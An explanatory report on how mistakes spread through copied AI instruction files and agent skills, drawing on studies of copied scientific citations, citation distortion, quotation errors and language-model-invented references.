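# How errors propagate through copied prompts, agent skills and reusable AI instructions

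## What reusable AI instructions are and how people share them

Reusable AI instructions are texts that tell an AI system how to do a task, kept so that their writers or others can use them again. They range from a few lines saved from a chat window to a folder of documents and scripts that a company gives to all its programmers. Most are plain files that people can easily share by copying, but copying also spreads any mistakes. Those mistakes can do damage because a program often reads the instructions and acts on them.

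### What an agent can do

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to open a file, run a command or search the web. The model requests an action, a tool carries it out, the result goes back to the model as text, and the model generates the next step. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete.

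*How Claude Code works* describes one such agent, Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic makes for programmers. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error output, find and edit the source files, and run the tests again. It can access the files in the folder where the user starts it and run any command the user could type in a terminal, including commands that install software or make changes on remote servers.

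Terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code no longer ask users to approve each step by default. Instead, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking. Users can still choose a manual mode that asks before file edits and commands. Claude Code also saves a snapshot of each file before editing it, so users can undo edits, but they can't use snapshots to undo a command's changes to a remote database. These safeguards help more with dangerous commands than with honest mistakes, most of which don't look dangerous.

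### Prompts, instruction files and skills

A prompt is text that someone gives a language model to tell it what to do. People write many prompts for a single task, but they also save and share the ones that seemed to work. The system prompt contains standing instructions that whoever deploys the model sets in advance.

An instruction file is a text file that a coding agent reads at the start of every session in a project. It is stored in the project's repository, usually on GitHub, with the project's other files and their change history. Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md. Many other agents look for AGENTS.md, a format that OpenAI contributed to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. According to the AGENTS.md website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format. It has no required fields, but a typical file lists commands for installing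 and testing the project and some style rules. An agent that finds test commands in the file will try to run them.

Anthropic advises users to add a line to CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file, when Claude makes the same mistake a second time or when they have to repeat a correction from the last session. Claude Code can also write the first version of the file after looking through the code, so a mistake in the file may come from either a model or a person. The agent treats the file "as context, not enforced configuration", which means that the model generally follows it but the software doesn't force it to. The model's training determines how it ranks the file against other instructions.

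A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts and other documents, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic introduced the format on October 16, 2025, the date on its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). It published the format as an open standard on December 18, according to a note at the top of the same page. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of skill files, and *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security study, both misdate the open standard to October. The error is harmless, but anyone who takes the date from either paper will repeat it.

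Agent Skills' *Specification*, the document that defines the format, requires very little. SKILL.md must open with a header that gives a name and a description, and the instructions below it can take any form. Here is an invented example:

```
---
name: release-notes
description: Writes release notes from a project's change
  history. Use when the user asks for release notes.
---

# Release notes

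You are a world-class technical writer.

1. List the changes with `git log --since-last-tag`.
2. Group them under New, Fixed and Removed.
3. Save the result in `docs/CHANGES.md`.
4. Run `scripts/check_links.py` and repair broken links.
```

(Git is the program that keeps a repository's history, and `git log` prints that history.)

A prompt reaches the model when someone sends it. The agent software loads a project's main instruction file in full at the start of each session, even if the file is irrelevant to the day's task. Skills load in stages, as Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes. At startup, the agent software puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt, using about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. If the user then asks for release notes, the model matches the request to a skill's description and opens that skill's SKILL.md. The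 body of the file enters the context, the text available to the model while it works, only at this point. The model opens other documents in the skill's folder if the body refers to them and the task needs them. Scripts come last. The agent runs them, and the model normally receives their output but not their code.

The effect of a mistake depends on where in the skill's folder it sits. A poor description can keep a skill from loading, or load it for the wrong job. A mistake in the body has no effect until a matching task comes up, perhaps months after installation. A faulty link checker in the example might wrongly print "all links work", and the model would probably rely on that result. Destefanis and colleagues observe that no compiler or type checker (programs that catch certain faults in code before it runs) verifies the model's choice of skill, and that unclear instructions may lead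 to incomplete or incorrect work without any explicit error.

### Installing a package and copying a folder

Anthropic's documentation tells users to treat adding a skill like installing software. In one respect the comparison flatters skills, because software has better plumbing.

Programmers mostly share code as packages through a registry, a public service that lists packages or skills for others to install. The main registry for JavaScript is npm. According to npm's *package.json*, every published package has a name and a version number, which together identify it uniquely, and changes to the package should come with a new version. A project that uses the package lists its name and a range of acceptable versions in a file. For instance, the range "1.2.x" includes 1.2.0 and 1.2.1 but not 1.3.0.

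This declared dependency makes updating mechanical. npm's *Updating packages downloaded from the registry* explains that `npm outdated` lists the packages that have newer versions and `npm update` fetches them. If a package's author fixes a bug in version 1.2.1, a project still on 1.2.0 can find out and get the fix in a minute, provided somebody runs the commands.

A folder copied by hand has none of this. Its SKILL.md has a name, but no authority assigns names, so unrelated skills can share one. The specification shows a version number only as an example of optional extra data, and it has no field for the source. No command can look for a newer version, because the copy doesn't record where it came from. When Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) tried to trace skills from the registry skills.sh into the projects that had adopted them, in *From Registry to Repository*, they therefore had to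 match skills by name and then measure how much of the text agreed.

Copying is a normal way to share skills. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Skills*, suggested that teams share skills through version control and mentioned adding a folder by hand as an alternative to installing through plugins. Some repositories are catalogs that collect many skills, often by other people, and others copy from them in bulk. By July 2026, about half of the 3.8 million skill files that Destefanis and colleagues found on public GitHub duplicated another file byte for byte.

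Better tools do exist. According to Vercel Labs' *skills*, the skills.sh installer fetches a skill from any repository with one command and can update it later. GitHub (2026) went further in April with the `gh skill` command. When it installs a skill, it writes the source repository, the version and a hash (a fingerprint computed from the content) into the header of SKILL.md, so the record stays with the file even if someone copies it onward. An update command then compares the hash with the source. If someone installed the skill by hand, the command has to prompt the user for its source, according to GitHub's *gh skill update*.

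Agent Plugins 1.0, a common package format introduced in August 2026, wraps skills in a folder with a small manifest. Kirschner (2026) explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that the format deliberately leaves registries, updates and the record of origin to the makers of each agent. No registry has the standing for skills that npm has for JavaScript packages. Destefanis and colleagues go further and write that skills have no central registry or package manager, which is a little too strong given that skills.sh and `gh skill` are in use. Whether a skill can receive a correction depends on how someone added it.

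### Errors, and what counts as checking

In this report, an error is a line that its author meant to be useful but that makes an agent fail or do worse work when the agent follows it. Attackers also plant harmful instructions in skills, and these spread through the same copying but require different defenses.

The invented skill above contains three kinds of error. Git has no option called `--since-last-tag`, so that line was wrong from the start, though it sounds plausible and either a person or a model could have written it. When a language model makes up plausible content like this, it is usually called hallucination. The line about `docs/CHANGES.md` may have been correct when it was written and become wrong when the project moved its list of changes to another file, which makes it a stale instruction. "You are a world-class technical writer" is meant to get better work out of a model,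 but nobody has tested it. It may help, do nothing, or make the notes worse.

Different checks catch these problems. Running the command once exposes the invented option. A single run won't catch staleness, because the line can work that day and fail after the next reorganization, so someone has to check again whenever the project changes. Ordinary runs can't show whether the line about the technical writer helps. For that, someone has to give the agent the same tasks with and without the line and compare the results. Anthropic recommends a version of this test, in which skill authors first try the agent on representative tasks, see where it struggles, and then write the skill to fill the gap. Without such a test, an author can only point to other people using the advice. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation says of its own AGENTS.md format that "adoption isn't evidence", because a format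 can spread through convenience or because everyone else is using it.

Provenance and verification are also easy to confuse. Provenance is a record of where a text came from, which version it came from, and who changed it. Verification means checking the content against something other than another copy of it, such as a package registry, the code or a test. Finding the same line in fifty other repositories does not verify it, since all fifty may have been copied from one file. A skill can also have a detailed provenance record without having been verified. `gh skill` records the source in detail, but GitHub warns that it does not verify the skills themselves. Even tools with "validate" in their names may check only the form. The specification's own validator checks that the header is valid and follows the naming rules, so the release-notes skill would pass despite its faults. Claude Code's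 audit command for instruction files comes closer to verification because its checks include looking for references to files and commands that don't exist.

An error of any kind begins when someone introduces it into a file, which others then copy. As copies and signs of approval accumulate, people come to trust the file, and eventually an agent acts on the error. Someone may later correct the original, but the correction may not reach the copies.

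Gao and colleagues see the main difference from ordinary documentation in how the instructions are used. A person who reads an outdated manual can notice the discrepancy and work around it, whereas with an agent "stale guidance is executed rather than read". That seems too sweeping for the invented Git option, where Git would print an error message and a capable model would probably try another command. It fits the misplaced file much better. The agent would save the notes in the old location without an error, and the user might not find out until someone asked why the release had no notes.

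Copying is harder to observe, because a copied line looks the same whether or not the person who copied it checked it first. Researchers who study scientific citations faced this problem before agents existed, and they used other people's misprints to get around it.

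## What repeated misprints show about copied citations

Each entry in a scientific paper's reference list typically gives the cited work's journal, volume, first page and year. An author can take these details from the work itself or copy them from another paper's list. If an author gives page 118 for a paper that begins on page 1181, and an earlier author made the same misprint, the later author probably copied it.

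In 2002 Simkin and Roychowdhury, two electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used this idea to estimate how common copying is. They concluded in *Read before you cite!* that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it. They counted as a reader anyone who at least consulted a trusted source, such as the paper itself or a heavily used database, when writing the reference. This definition includes someone who only looked at the title page, but excludes someone who studied the whole paper and then copied the reference from a colleague's list.

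### Counting misprints in one reference

Misprints are rare, so the method needs a paper with thousands of citations. Simkin and Roychowdhury chose a 1973 physics paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless, which begins on page 1181 of volume 6 of the *Journal of Physics C*. By late 2002, the citation database of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI) listed about 4,300 citations to it, and 196 of them had a misprint in the volume, page or year. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted two misprints as the same only if every digit matched. The 196 misprints included just 45 different ones, and the most common appeared 78 times.

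Someone had to make each of the 45 misprints first. The other 151 citations repeat a misprint that was already in print, so their authors presumably copied. If the 45 originators get the benefit of the doubt and count as readers, the share of readers among the 196 is the number of distinct misprints, D, divided by the total number of misprints, T:

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 = 0.23

This assumes that people rarely make the same slip by chance, and the first paper supported that assumption with a wrong figure. It gave 10,000 as the number of ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong, but there are only 36, since each of the four digits can turn into nine others. In a longer follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury dropped the figure and looked at the misprints people actually make. About two thirds of the distinct ones had a single wrong digit, a missing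 or extra digit, or two neighboring digits of the page number swapped. A typical reference allows a little over fifty such slips. If each were equally likely, any particular one should turn up about 4 times among 196 misprints. For chance alone to produce 78 occurrences, about 40% of the people who made a slip would have had to make that one.

Some misprints show signs of copying that don't depend on probability. Simkin and Roychowdhury found citations in which the author, journal, volume and year were all correct but the page number was completely different. They suspect that the citer, while copying from a reference list, took the page number from a neighboring entry by mistake. Citers are even less likely to repeat a wrong title by accident. *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, an article on the University of Groningen blog Mindwise, describes a 2012 editorial that cited Robert Rosenthal's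 "The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results" as "An introduction to the file drawer problem". Another 21 papers then cited Rosenthal's paper under the wrong title.

### From misprints to all citations

The simple ratio doesn't account for the possibility that the 45 originators were also copying when they made their errors, for instance by mistyping a correct entry from someone else's list. It also covers only the 196 misprinted citations, while we want to know about all 4,300.

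Simkin and Roychowdhury filled both gaps with a model. Each new citer is equally likely to find the reference in any paper that already cites the original. The citer takes the citation details from the original with probability R, and otherwise copies them from the citing paper. In either case, the citer adds a new misprint with probability M.

Let N be the number of citations so far and T the number that contain a misprint. The next citation can add to T in two ways. The citer may make a new misprint, which has probability M. Or the citer may copy (probability 1 − R) from a paper that has a misprint (probability T/N) and do so accurately (probability 1 − M). On average, then, each new citation increases T by

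M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N

After very many citations the misprinted share, T/N, settles at a constant level. To keep the share constant, T has to grow by exactly T/N per citation, so the expression above must equal T/N. Solving for T/N gives

T/N = M / (R + M − RM)

If everyone consults the original, R is 1 and the misprinted share equals M, the rate of new misprints. The share is much larger when few people consult the original, because copying repeats each misprint.

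The rate of fresh slips can be estimated from the data. If every new slip differs from the earlier ones, the number of distinct misprints is D = NM, so M = D/N. For the Kosterlitz-Thouless paper that is 45/4,301, or about 1%. Putting D/N in place of M and rearranging gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

With the paper's numbers, R is 0.23 × 4,105/4,256, or 0.22. The second factor is close to 1 whenever misprints are rare, so the crude ratio of 0.23 was nearly right.

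A real paper never quite reaches the constant level. It starts with no misprints at all, and a slip made late has had little time to spread. Starting the calculation from one correct citation adds a correction:

T/N = (M/x) × (1 − 1/N^x), where x = R + M − RM

This equation gives no simple formula for R, but a computer can solve it, and the estimate falls to 0.17. The correction matters most when few people consult the original. If R were zero, the equation would predict about 360 misprints in total for this paper, so D/T would still be about 0.12 even though nobody had consulted the original. When R is small, T/D also grows roughly with the logarithm of N, so Simkin and Roychowdhury warn that someone who relied on the simple ratio could come to believe that famous papers are read less than others.

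They also worked out a version in which only people who consult the original make mistakes, and people who copy, as with cut and paste, never do. That is closer to what happens when someone copies a file. New misprints appear at a rate of RM per citation, so D = NMR. Copying passes on correct and misprinted references at the same rate, so the misprinted share stays at M, the rate at which people who consult the original make misprints, and T = NM. This gives D/T = R, so the crude ratio is right on average, for the original reason that everyone who introduces a misprint has consulted the source.

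#### Why misprinted citations are a biased sample

In the main model, by contrast, the simple ratio is nearly right, but the reasoning behind it is wrong. *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury's 2006 article for a general audience, explains the problem, and their later work repeats the explanation. If copiers and readers are equally prone to slips, only a fraction R of the 45 originators consulted the original, which is about 10 people, or 5% of the 196. Misprinted citations are therefore a biased sample, with a far smaller share of readers than citations in general.

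The ratio still holds because a second argument leads to it. On average, 151/45, or about 3.4, people copied each misprint, including those who copied from copies. People who copy a reference don't know whether it is right, so they should also make about 3.4 copies of each correct reference taken from the original. The share of citations taken from the original is then 1/(1 + 3.4), or 0.23 again. Accounting for new misprints made during copying gives 0.22, as in the full formula.

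The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a misprint doesn't affect copying. A wrong page number may send some people to the original, because they can't find the paper at the page cited. If so, people would copy misprints less often than correct references, and the true share of readers would be lower than the estimate.

### Twelve famous papers

The result for one paper could be due to chance, but the follow-up covered twelve well-known works in physics. The table lists five that show the range. The columns after the counts give R from the simple ratio, the full formula, the formula corrected for a limited number of citations, and simulations.

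| Cited paper | Citations | Misprints | Distinct | D/T | Formula | Corrected | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson 1974 | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 0.12 | 0.11 | none | 0.10 |
| Kosterlitz and Thouless 1973 | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Bak and Tang 1989 | 397 | 61 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld 1987 | 1,717 | 33 | 14 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
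| Feigenbaum 1978 | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Across all twelve papers, the simple ratio ranges from 12% to 58%. Simkin and Roychowdhury give the average as 27%, which is the ratio for all the papers' misprints combined (248 distinct out of 914). The plain average of the twelve ratios is 35%. It is higher because the two papers with the most misprints, by Wilson and by Kosterlitz and Thouless, have the lowest ratios and so lower the combined figure.

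The simulations account for chance. An early misprint can spread widely or die out, so the same R can produce very different misprint totals. For each paper, Simkin and Roychowdhury fixed the number of distinct misprints, scattered them at random among the citations, and ran the copying process a million times, trying values of R from 0 to 0.9. The more often a value produced exactly the observed total, the more probable they considered it. If all twelve papers share a single R, the median estimate is 18%, and R is below 34% with 95% probability. Their headline figure, that authors copy about 70–90% of citations, reflects this range.

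They tested whether a single R could fit every paper, even though the separate estimates differ by a factor of five. They set R to 0.2 for each paper and checked where the real misprint totals fell among the simulated ones. The fit was good. If the assumption were true, chance would produce a worse fit 91% of the time. Even for Wilson's paper, which had so many misprints that the corrected formula had no solution, about 5% of simulations matched or exceeded the real total of 263. However, a test on twelve papers could easily miss real differences in R between them, and the 34% limit depends on there being none.

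One prediction of the model fits less well. Common misprints should become more common, because more papers carry them and can pass them on. If misprints are ranked by how often they appear, their frequencies should fall off as a power of the rank, with an exponent of (1 − R)(1 − M), which can't exceed 1. The frequencies do follow this kind of curve, but two of the four exponents that Simkin and Roychowdhury fitted were above 1, including 1.05 for Kosterlitz and Thouless, which would imply a negative share of readers. They point out that the exponent is a poor guide to R when R is small, so they estimate R from the totals. The poor fit may also arise because people don't pick the paper they copy from at random. If many authors copied from the same popular review, one slip in it could account for a large part of T.

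Famous papers may also be unusual. R is the chance that someone consults the original after finding it in another paper's reference list. Some people come across a paper directly instead, which hardly matters in the model for a paper with thousands of citations but raises the share of citers who read the original to about 44% for a paper with ten. Taking R as 0.2, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that this share averages 33% for papers in one large journal, *Physical Review D*.

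An earlier mistake by Simkin and Roychowdhury provides a rough check on that number. They had reported data on more than 24,000 papers from the journal, but in *Theory of citing* (2011) they admit that 5,735 of these were misprinted references to other papers. The misprints accounted for 17,382 citations, which makes D/T 0.33. These data came from SPIRES, a physics database, so the repetition of misprints isn't peculiar to ISI.

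### Whether the repeats were really copies

Authors sometimes repeat their own misprints in later papers, which is not copying from someone else. To see how much this mattered, Simkin and Roychowdhury checked all 196 misprinted citations of Kosterlitz and Thouless. When they counted repeats by papers that shared an author as one misprint, the total fell by 39 and D/T rose from 23% to 29%. They also got 29% when they instead took only the 11 cases in which the originator of a misprint repeated it, and counted those as citations by readers rather than copiers. They did not redo the full model with these corrections.

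A bigger worry was that the database itself could introduce errors. Stegmann (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, a mailing-list post named after the paper it criticizes, identified the misprint that appeared 78 times as page 118 instead of 1181. He looked up five of the papers that supposedly contained it. Two did, but the other three had the correct page number, and the database was wrong. Eugene Garfield, who founded the citation index that Simkin and Roychowdhury had used, raised a related problem in another mailing-list discussion, *A mathematical theory of citing* (Garfield, 2007). He explained that the index groups variants of a reference together and may choose a wrong variant as the heading, which would make it look as if everyone in the group had made the same mistake. He wrote that the only way to be sure was to check the citing papers.

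By then Simkin and Roychowdhury had checked a sample against the printed articles. Of 88 citations with misprints according to ISI, 72 had exactly the same misprint in the article. The other 16, or 18%, were correct there, apart from small inaccuracies such as a missing initial. They call this noise they can live with. That seems fair for the database as a whole, but it doesn't quite answer Stegmann, who complained about the one misprint that contributes most to the result. Five papers are too few to settle the rate for that misprint. But even if the database had introduced all 78 cases of it, 44 distinct misprints would remain among 118, and D/T would be 0.37. The estimate would rise a good deal, but most citations would still be copies.

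The same calculation helps answer the objection that some slips are much more likely than others. Dropping the last digit of a page number may well account for more than one slip in fifty, and Simkin and Roychowdhury agree that the relative chances of different slips need more study. The calculation still gives 0.37 if that slip is left out.

In the discussion with Garfield, Quentin Burrell, of the Isle of Man International Business School, wrote that "elementary, yet crucial, arithmetic mistakes" in the original work had led to the conclusion that only copying could explain the data. He didn't list the mistakes, but he may have meant the 10,000 possible page numbers. He thought the later papers showed only that a model of copying was consistent with the data, and that other models might be too. He was right about the logic, but a rival model would have to explain why dozens of authors printed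 the same wrong digits, and none of the critics offered one that did so without copying or database errors.

Older studies that compared texts directly also found copying, but at very different rates. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe one by Hoerman and Nowicke, who examined a passage from the philosopher Ortega that two sociologists had quoted with three distortions. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, and six of them had all three distortions. Broadus looked at 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and an article whose title the book got wrong. Only 34 of them, or 23%, had the same wrong title. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Broadus's method detects only copying that traces back to the book. It can't distinguish an author who copied the correct title from somewhere else from one who read the article.

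### Copying a reference and reading the paper

News reports mostly left out the special meaning of "reader". Muir (2002) wrote in the *New Scientist* story *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* that most scientists "do not bother to read the original". In *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), the US Office of Research Integrity passed on a similar account from *Nature*, reporting that the study had concluded that four out of five citing authors did not read the paper.

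Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten objected to the *New Scientist* version in his CITP blog post *Sloppy Science*. He called it a fallacy to assume that someone who copied a reference had never read the paper, since he had often read a paper one day and looked up its citation details elsewhere on another. Garfield made the same point five years later, writing that copying a reference is a quick way to identify a paper you once read and now need to cite.

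Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated this and thought such cases were rare. They argued that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much work as writing one from the original, so people who had the original at hand had little reason to copy. They also argued that a person who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably notice the misprint. Neither argument fits Felten's case well, because he no longer had the paper in front of him when he needed the reference. In their follow-up, they said that alternative explanations needed data rather than anecdotes, and that the most natural assumption was that a person who copies a reference hasn't read the paper. They conceded that nobody could rigorously prove this. But they had no data on reading either, and they bear some of the burden of proof.

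Simkin and Roychowdhury's later work relies on the assumption less. *A mathematical theory of citing* (2007) puts R at 0.2 ± 0.1 and uses copying to explain how some papers accumulate many citations. They note that this model works even if people do read the papers whose references they copy, as long as a paper's quality doesn't affect whether they cite it. The article also offers some indirect support for low readership. In a study of papers posted online, the correlation between how often a paper was read and how often it was cited was only about 0.45, so readings explained about 20% of the variation in citations. The match with R = 0.2 is a coincidence. Many people could read a paper without citing it, which would weaken the correlation even if everyone who cited the paper had read it.

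Sidney Redner, a Boston University physicist who studies citation statistics, agreed that many citations do not follow from reading the original. He told Ball, who covered the study for *Nature*, that he might have guessed about 50% did. That is above the 34% limit from the twelve papers, but his guess was about whether people had read the paper, and the limit applies to where their references came from. Both numbers could be about right if some of the people who copied a reference had also read the paper.

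*Who reads and who cites?* supports the finding on copying with a different kind of model. It compares the structure of a large citation network with networks generated by simulated authors, and estimates that about 85% of references are copied from other papers. The estimate doesn't rely on misprints, so database errors like the one Stegmann found can't explain it, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulated authors resemble real ones.

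Surveys measure reading more directly, although they rely on what people are willing to admit. Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019), in *Literature practices*, asked 112 researchers in psychology and education about articles they had recently published. Many reported reading sources selectively or citing them secondhand, and according to Mindwise, more than three quarters admitted to having read only parts of papers they cited. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their citations. In 54% of cases, the cited paper had little or no influence on them. Citations of the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence, and authors read papers more superficially if they thought poorly of them. Famous papers, the only ones with enough misprints to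 study, therefore seem to be read more carefully than most. This is compatible with the model's higher share of readers for obscure papers, since someone can consult a paper and barely read it.

Reading a source before copying it wouldn't catch every error anyway. Mindwise describes a 1986 test of how well psychologists understand statistics. The test presents an experiment with two groups of 20 people and gives the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, as 18 instead of 38. Researchers repeated the test several times, and four later publications reprinted the description almost word for word. The researchers had plainly read it, since they were using it to show that other people misunderstood basic statistics. They changed the wording and punctuation slightly but left the 18.

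## How repetition makes an unsupported source look established

A misprinted page number wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, but the wrong 18 in the statistics test is worse because a reader who trusts it learns something false. A false claim can also seem more credible each time someone repeats it. Readers tend to assume that the person citing a source looked at it and found it adequate, so a claim with fifty citations seems better supported than one with two.

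That would be a fair inference if the authors had all checked independently. Suppose anyone who goes to the source notices a false claim half the time. If ten authors each checked, the chance that all ten missed the error would be about one in a thousand. If only the first checked and the other nine copied the claim, it would be one in two. If two of the ten checked, roughly the share the misprint studies suggest, it would be one in four. A reader sees the same ten citations in each case.

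### A number from a lecture

People can rarely say where a copied claim began. In *Scientific telephone* (2024), Drotos, Larson and McMullin were able to trace one to its origin because Larson had helped spread it. In 1974 Vernon Ahmadjian, a prominent lichen researcher, told a seminar of graduate students that lichens dominate 8% of the Earth's land surface. Nobody asked where the number came from. Larson, one of the students, repeated it in a conference talk in 1986 and in the proceedings a year later, without crediting Ahmadjian. In 1995 Ahmadjian used the figure in a letter to the journal *BioScience* and credited it to Larson, evidently unaware that it was his own.

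The number now had two apparent sources, both written by specialists, but neither was based on a measurement. Nobody has ever surveyed the world's lichens in a way that could produce such a figure. Still, 76 peer-reviewed articles repeat it. Of these, 35 cite Larson, 32 cite Ahmadjian, five cite someone else and four cite nobody. Other papers have cited the 76 articles at least 4,125 times, though mostly for something other than this number.

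The claim also changed as articles repeated it. At least 12 articles stated it as certain, and 17 changed the number to one between 6% and 10%. At least 18 replaced "dominated" with another idea, such as cover or diversity. These changes make the common origin harder to see. A reader who finds 6% in one paper and 8% in another might take them for two separate estimates that roughly agree. The story of the 1974 lecture depends on Larson's memory, but anyone can check that the two printed sources contain no evidence.

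Debunkings can spread in the same way. According to a popular story, a misplaced decimal point made spinach appear to have ten times its real iron content, until German scientists found the mistake in the 1930s. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, describes how Ole Bjørn Rekdal's paper "Academic Urban Legends" traced this story back, building on earlier research by the criminologist Mike Sutton. The citations don't lead back to any such error or correction, and the names of the German scientists vary between versions. Spinach really is an unremarkable source of iron, which may be why so few people questioned the story.

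A sound debunking can also help spread the myth. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, Letrud and Hernes (2019) examined 613 articles that cited three papers exposing scientific myths. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth and only 40 took a stand against it.

### Greenberg's citation network

The lichen figure had no evidence for or against it, but Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a claim with evidence on both sides. The claim was that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibers produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is a protein known for its role in damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg, a neurologist, searched 766 papers and found 242 with statements about whether the protein and its precursors are abnormally present in these patients' muscle. He recorded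 the statements and the 675 citations supporting them, and mapped them as a network. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data on the question.

Greenberg compared citations to ten papers with such data. Four supported the claim, but all four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered a total of 35 patients. No muscle fibers were affected in 28 patients, and the other seven had five or fewer affected fibers, when a typical biopsy contains thousands. Yet 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers went to the four supportive ones. Greenberg calls this citation bias. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so hostility to a rival group doesn't explain the bias.

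He uses the word amplification for growth in support that comes from citations to papers with no data on the question, such as reviews. To measure it, he counted citation paths, which are chains of citations linking one paper to another. If 1,000 paths already start from a review, a new paper that cites the review adds 1,001 paths with one citation. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The path count therefore exaggerates how far the belief had spread, but the paths do show which papers it spread through. One review lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by a single research group lay on 95%, compared with about 8% expected for four papers picked at random.

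Greenberg's third category, invention, covers citations that create support where the source offers none. The table gives four forms of it.

| Form of invention | What the citing author does | Example from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversion | Cites a paper but changes its meaning | Three papers described a study as confirming the claim, although it found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two |
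| Citation transmutation | Turns a hypothesis into a fact | One paper suggested that deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the flat statement that they come first |
| Dead-end citation | Cites a paper that doesn't address the point | Nine of the 37 citations for the idea that the protein builds up before other damage |
| Back-door invention | Cites an abstract as if it were a full peer-reviewed paper | Seven papers did this, in 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

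A fifth form is a title that announces experimental results when the paper reports no such experiment. These distortions can have large effects later, as when the three diverted citations in the table grew into 7,848 supportive paths over ten years. The US National Institutes of Health also released nine funded grant proposals that discussed the claim, and Greenberg found citation bias or invention in eight of them.

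To see how much citation bias mattered, he simulated a network in which authors who made the claim also acknowledged comparable contrary evidence available at the time. He then ranked the papers in both networks with an algorithm like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The ten top papers in the real network all supported the claim, but five of the six neglected papers also ranked as authorities in the simulated one.

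Greenberg did no experiments on the claim, so although he showed that belief in it went beyond the published evidence, the claim could still be true. He also had to interpret the authors' statements, and other readers might classify some of them differently. But his explanation doesn't require much bad faith. He suggests that the field may have been in an information cascade, in which people see an advantage in following the prevailing view rather than their own knowledge. No review mentioned the contrary data, so many authors may not have known about it. A later study applied his method to surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. According to *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, it found a similar pattern, in which believers in the surgery cited each other heavily and an article questioning whether it works received only two citations.

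### How often a source fails to support the claim

Greenberg chose his example, so it can't show how common the problem is. Baethge and Jergas (2025) provide the best recent estimate for medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 cited claims against their sources, and found errors in 16.9% of the claims (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

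About half of these errors were major (8.0% of all claims), which usually means the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one example, authors stated that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate hasn't improved since the 1980s.

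The studies vary so much that, by Baethge and Jergas's calculation, a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The total also includes secondary citations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper. The claim Greenberg studied grew through such citations, though some people would call them poor etiquette more than errors. The pooled rate doesn't show how many of the wrong claims were copied, because two authors who each misread a paper in the same way count the same as one who misread it and another who copied the mistake.

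### References to papers that don't exist

In all these cases, the cited paper was real and could be checked. Language models can also cite papers that don't exist, with believable titles and often the names of real researchers. To count these citations, an auditor has to tell invented papers from real ones that have garbled titles or are missing from the databases. Two large audits published in 2026 did this in different ways.

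Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared papers from before and after language models came into wide use to estimate how many references were invented. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, and in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched for each title in two scholarly databases and found 95.1% of them. After removing items that weren't academic works and repairing badly extracted titles, they had 1.54% left, which they looked up in Google Scholar. The share still unmatched was fairly stable through late 2022 and then rose. They treated the earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the excess as invented, so they didn't have to decide whether any particular reference was invented.

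By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued through December. Most affected papers had only a few. The excess was larger in subfields where authors seemed to use language models more, with a correlation of 0.44. This is consistent with models causing most of the rise but doesn't prove that they did.

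Peer review removed few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. This figure covers only biology.

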